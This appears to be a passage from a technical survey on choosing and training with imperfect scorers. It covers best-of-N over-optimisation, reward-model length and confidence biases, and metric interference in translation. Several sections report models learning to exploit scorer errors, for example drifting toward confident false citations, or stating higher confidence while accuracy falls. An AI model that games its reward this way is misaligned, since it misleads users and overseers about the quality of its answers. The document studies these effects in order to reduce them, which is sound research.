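Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, explain how repeated training can eliminate good answers even if the scorer treats them all equally. Their analysis concerns reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every correct answer. Suppose a model can solve a problem by two methods, with probabilities $\pi(y_1)$ and $\pi(y_2)$, and draws $K$ samples per update. The commoner method appears in more samples and so gets more reinforcement. The expected change in the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is proportional to

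$$K\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big).$$

The gap therefore widens faster and faster, and eventually the rarer method stops appearing. With eight samples per update, a method with a probability of 2% is missing from 85% of the batches, so it gets no reinforcement from them. In a small simulation, a model that started with equal probabilities still converged on a single answer at random.

Repeated DPO uses a different loss but the same sampling step. If A, B, C and D were all correct, a builder picking one at random would choose a paraphrase three times out of four. The next round's pool would then probably contain even fewer answers like D. DivPO counters this by preferring the rare answer. That may be why, with fresh samples in the task of inventing people, it kept its variety while ordinary DPO lost most of it.

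Lochab and colleagues' remedy gives more weight to correct answers that the model underuses. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it raised the share of AIME24 competition problems solved within 64 attempts by up to 10 points, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same. Unlike the extra variety from DIVE, this variety helped the models solve more problems.

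## What happens when the scorer is wrong?

When the scorer makes mistakes, an answer can be selected because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. A larger pool offers more chances of both.

Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Quality and noise then contribute equally to the spread of the scores. If an answer's score is $s$ above average, its expected quality is above average by

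$$s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}=\frac{s}{2}.$$

On average, only half of the winner's lead is real, and the rest comes from scorer error. In the running example, D scores 0.86 above the average of the five candidates, so its expected real lead would be 0.43. D is still the best choice because halving every lead leaves the order unchanged.

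Noise of this kind makes selection less effective but never harmful. Rare, large errors are different. Suppose instead that the scorer is exactly right about 99% of answers but gives the other 1%, which are of average quality, an enormous score. The leads below are in standard deviations of true quality:

| Candidates | Score lead, equal noise | Real lead, equal noise | Pools with a wildly overrated answer | Real lead, 1% wildly overrated |
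|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 5% | 1.11 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 18% | 1.53 |
| 60 | 3.28 | 1.64 | 45% | 1.27 |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 87% | 0.37 |
| 400 | 4.20 | 2.10 | 98% | 0.05 |

When the scorer's errors are rare, the selected answer's true quality peaks at a little over 20 candidates and then falls almost to that of a random sample. The scorer is nearly perfect on ordinary answers, so a test on random pairs would hardly reveal the problem.

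### The over-optimisation curve

Researchers call this rise and fall over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for such an experiment, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with the small models and graded them with the large one.

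For best-of-N, the large model's score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$, where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the small reward model. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

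Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their curves fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. The size of the model writing the answers had little effect on where the curves peaked. The experiment can't capture people's labelling mistakes, because it treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition.

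### When best-of-N degrades

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the decline with a bound on the scorer's error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root mean squared error on ordinary answers from the SFT model. Best-of-N multiplies each answer's probability by some factor $w$, which averages 1 over ordinary answers and never exceeds $N$. The average of $w^2$ is therefore at most $N$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

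$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{winners}}\big[|\text{error}|\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w\,|\text{error}|\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]}\;\varepsilon\le\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

Among best-of-64 winners, the average error can be as much as eight times $\varepsilon$. A small pool has the opposite problem, because it may contain no good answer. Huang and colleagues combine the two effects. Compared with a target policy $\pi^*$, best-of-N falls short in true reward by at most about

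$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,L}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $L$ is $\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, and $C$ is the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the target's answers. The bound applies once $N$ is larger than a multiple of $CL$. With the best possible $N$, the shortfall is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theoretical limit for any method is proportional to $\varepsilon$, which is much smaller when the scorer is accurate. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-N does no better than $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ for any $N$. Best-of-N comes close to the limit if $\pi^*$ is at most a moderate number of times as likely as the SFT model to give any particular answer, and $N$ is slightly above that number.

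Their alternative is a rejection-sampling rule with a different target:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}.$$

This policy maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large probability ratios much more heavily than KL does. The program draws $N$ answers and finds the $\lambda$ that makes their weights average 1. It then accepts each answer with probability proportional to its weight. For the five candidates at $\beta=0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.45, and the rule selects D 46% of the time, A 22%, B 18%, C 14% and E 0%.

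Under the chi-squared target, an answer's weight grows linearly with its reward, whereas under RSO's target it grows exponentially. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is overrated by a point and all the others have a reward of zero. At $\beta=0.1$, RSO's target gives the overrated answer a probability of 69%, and the chi-squared target gives it 0.1%.

If rewards are bounded and $\beta$ is fixed, Huang and colleagues' guarantee holds for every $N$ above a multiple of $R_{\max}/\beta$, with a logarithmic factor. With the right $\beta$, the rule reaches the theoretical limit, but that value depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which a builder usually doesn't know. For RSO's exponential target, the guarantee can fail at every value of $\beta$.

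Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on mathematics problems, with Phi-3-Mini writing the answers. These are the relative changes in accuracy compared with a single sample:

| Reward model | GSM8K, best of 8,192 | GSM8K, chi-squared rule | MATH, best of 8,192 | MATH, chi-squared rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
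| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

The new rule clearly helps with the weakest reward model on GSM8K. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error, even though the table uses the best $\beta$ for each setting. Changing the reward model affects the results more than changing the rule.

### From one answer to a training set

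An answer that the scorer overrates does harm once when a product selects it for a user, but in a training set the harm depends on whether the same mistake recurs across prompts.

Independent noise in the scores is fairly harmless, and pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates makes wrong labels less common. In the equal-noise example, the scorer mislabels 25% of random pairs but only about 8% of best-worst pairs from five candidates. The winner is worse than its score suggests, but it is usually still better than the loser.

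A recurring mistake is much worse. If the 1% of answers that the scorer overrates share a feature, such as a confident false citation, that feature appears in 45% of the chosen answers when the builder samples 60 candidates. DPO then trains the model to produce the feature more often, so the next round's candidates contain more of it.

Training itself can also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) related win rates judged by GPT-4 to how far DPO and similar methods had moved the model from the reference model. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes both this result and Gao and colleagues' as an inverted U. A builder therefore has to limit how long the model trains as well as how large the pool is.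 Huang and colleagues' guarantee covers only the selected answers, not a model trained on them.

The decline Xiao and colleagues saw with larger pools seemed to come mainly from the rejected answers, so over-optimisation of the chosen answer does not necessarily occur at ordinary pool sizes.

### Length and style

Length is the best-known feature that scorers reward for its own sake. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared incorrect solutions (184 words on average) with concise correct ones (171 words) and verbose correct ones (477 words).

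An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at picking the correct solution when the lengths were similar, but it usually picked the correct solution when that one was more verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

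Even a weak bias has a larger effect when pairs consist of the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. Across the five reward models, the absolute correlation between reward and length among 64 answers to the same prompt averaged 0.10. If reward and length are normally distributed with a correlation of +0.10, the higher-scoring answer is longer in 53% of random pairs and about 63% of best-worst pairs from 64 candidates. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

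All five reward models also penalised doubt. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began by admitting uncertainty. Selecting answers with such a model could therefore train the policy to sound confident. Fein and colleagues also found weak correlations between reward and the writing style of particular language models. When a pool mixes answers from several models, some may score higher because their style is familiar.

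Other researchers study smaller features of style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test built from human comparisons in which people preferred the shorter or more plainly formatted answer.

A bias toward longer answers can also enter a dataset without a scorer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. The chosen answer was longer in 82% of the pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters. In a dataset from the Olmo 2 family, it was longer in only 55% of the pairs.

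### Shared mistakes in minimum Bayes risk

Because MBR favours agreement, it can also select a mistake that many samples share.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared automatic scores with human ratings. They drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics to select one. Raters marked errors in the translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and the same rater marked every version of a passage.

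Automatic metrics showed large gains over greedy decoding, but the human ratings generally did not. People rated some selections significantly worse, including Chinese-to-English translations chosen by MBR with the metric MetricX. The scores for Chinese user reviews suggest why (lower is better, and the total includes other errors such as style):

| Selection | Fluency errors | Accuracy errors | Total |
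|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.51 | 1.23 | 2.28 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.22 | 2.36 | 2.93 |
| Average rank over many metrics | 0.34 | 1.35 | 2.06 |

MBR with MetricX made these translations more fluent but less accurate. In one case, a seller had written that an item had not shipped yet, and the selected translation said it was out of stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MetricX compares a candidate only with the other translations, not with the source, so it gives high scores to fluent errors that many of them share. The table covers one kind of text in one language pair, and the pattern was weaker elsewhere. On social media posts translated into German, MBR with MetricX scored slightly better than greedy decoding.

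Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR translations. Kovacs and colleagues think that greedy translations have since become so fluent that MBR improves on them less. In their study, people rated the greedy translations above the professional references for all six language pairs.

### When the selecting metric also judges

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, use the term metric interference for using the same or a related metric both to improve a model and to evaluate it. They tested this first on training data. From 10 million translation examples they selected 80,000, either at random or with one of three metrics, and trained Gemma-2B on each set. These are the English-to-Chinese results:

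| Examples chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET-QE | MetricX-QE (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 21.7 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.2 |
| xCOMET-QE | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 24.2 |
| MetricX-QE | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 23.1 |

On each of the three metrics, the model trained on data selected by that metric scored best. Nearly all the scores were better than with random selection, so filtering probably helped, but these metrics can't show which filter was best.

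Interference was stronger when MBR selected the final translation. With 20 candidates from the translation model Tower-v2-7B, selecting by COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. Judge models had the same problem. On Chinese-to-English translation, selecting with Prometheus raised the average Prometheus grade from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8.

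Pombal and colleagues did not test preference training. When Yang and colleagues lowered beta in the loss, BLEURT improved while COMET and BLEU fell, which is likely an example of how a wrong scorer affects preference training.

Evaluating with a different metric is a weak safeguard if both metrics were trained on similar data. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to other measures. At the 2024 WMT translation competition, a system that used MBR with COMET came first for all 11 language pairs in the organisers' automatic ranking, which used MetricX and a relative of COMET. It did not come first for all 11 in the human ranking.

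Pombal and colleagues then measured how well each metric's comparisons between this system and its rivals matched human comparisons. COMET, the interfering metric, scored 0.828, while xCOMET scored 0.820 and MetricX 0.822, so replacing COMET with either would not have helped. Their correction uses several other metrics to predict the score COMET would have given without interference. It also scored 0.828 overall, and improved on COMET only among the strongest systems, where it scored 0.685 against COMET's 0.678.

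### Remedies

A larger sampling beta makes RSO less sensitive to both overrated and good answers. Gao and colleagues found a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where a stronger KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the best quality reached at a given distance from the initial model. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Keeping only 8 of 64 candidates also reduces the effect of scoring errors. If the scorer greatly overrates 1% of answers, at most 16% of RSO's pairs contain one of them, compared with 47% when each pair consists of the best and worst of 64 candidates.

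Using several scorers helps if they make different mistakes. In the equal-noise example, averaging four scorers with independent errors raises the share of the winner's lead that is real from 50% to 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises only to 62%, and adding more scorers can't raise it above 67%. The best system in Kovacs and colleagues' human evaluation averaged the ranks from many metrics. It was significantly better than greedy decoding overall and came first for every language pair except English to Hindi. This is good evidence for combining scorers, although it comes from choosing translations rather than from training on them.

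Length caps like the one in LLM-jp-4 stop a builder from pairing a long answer with a much shorter one. They don't remove the scorer's other biases, and explicit penalties on length can make those worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with different penalties per token. At the largest penalty, answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions fell from 56% to 41% while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, the same training left accuracy and confidence at their original levels. A cap on pairs is gentler because it doesn't reward short answers, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test one.

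A correction to the reward model should be tested on answers to the same prompt, because selection compares those answers. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length calibration on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but within prompts, all four of the newer models ended up favouring shorter answers. Fein and colleagues got better results by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates verbose from concise answers, and removing it. The average correlation within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

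Human evaluation remains the most reliable check. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that use MBR or quality estimation. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate every system, with no preselection by metrics.

A dataset builder can do this on a small scale. If people relabel 100 pairs and disagree with the scorer on 8 of them, the true disagreement rate is probably between about 4% and 15%. Repeating the check with pools of 5, 20 and 64 candidates would show whether the winners keep improving as the pool grows. The raters need enough time and knowledge to check facts, because a quick reading can miss the same fluent errors that a metric misses.
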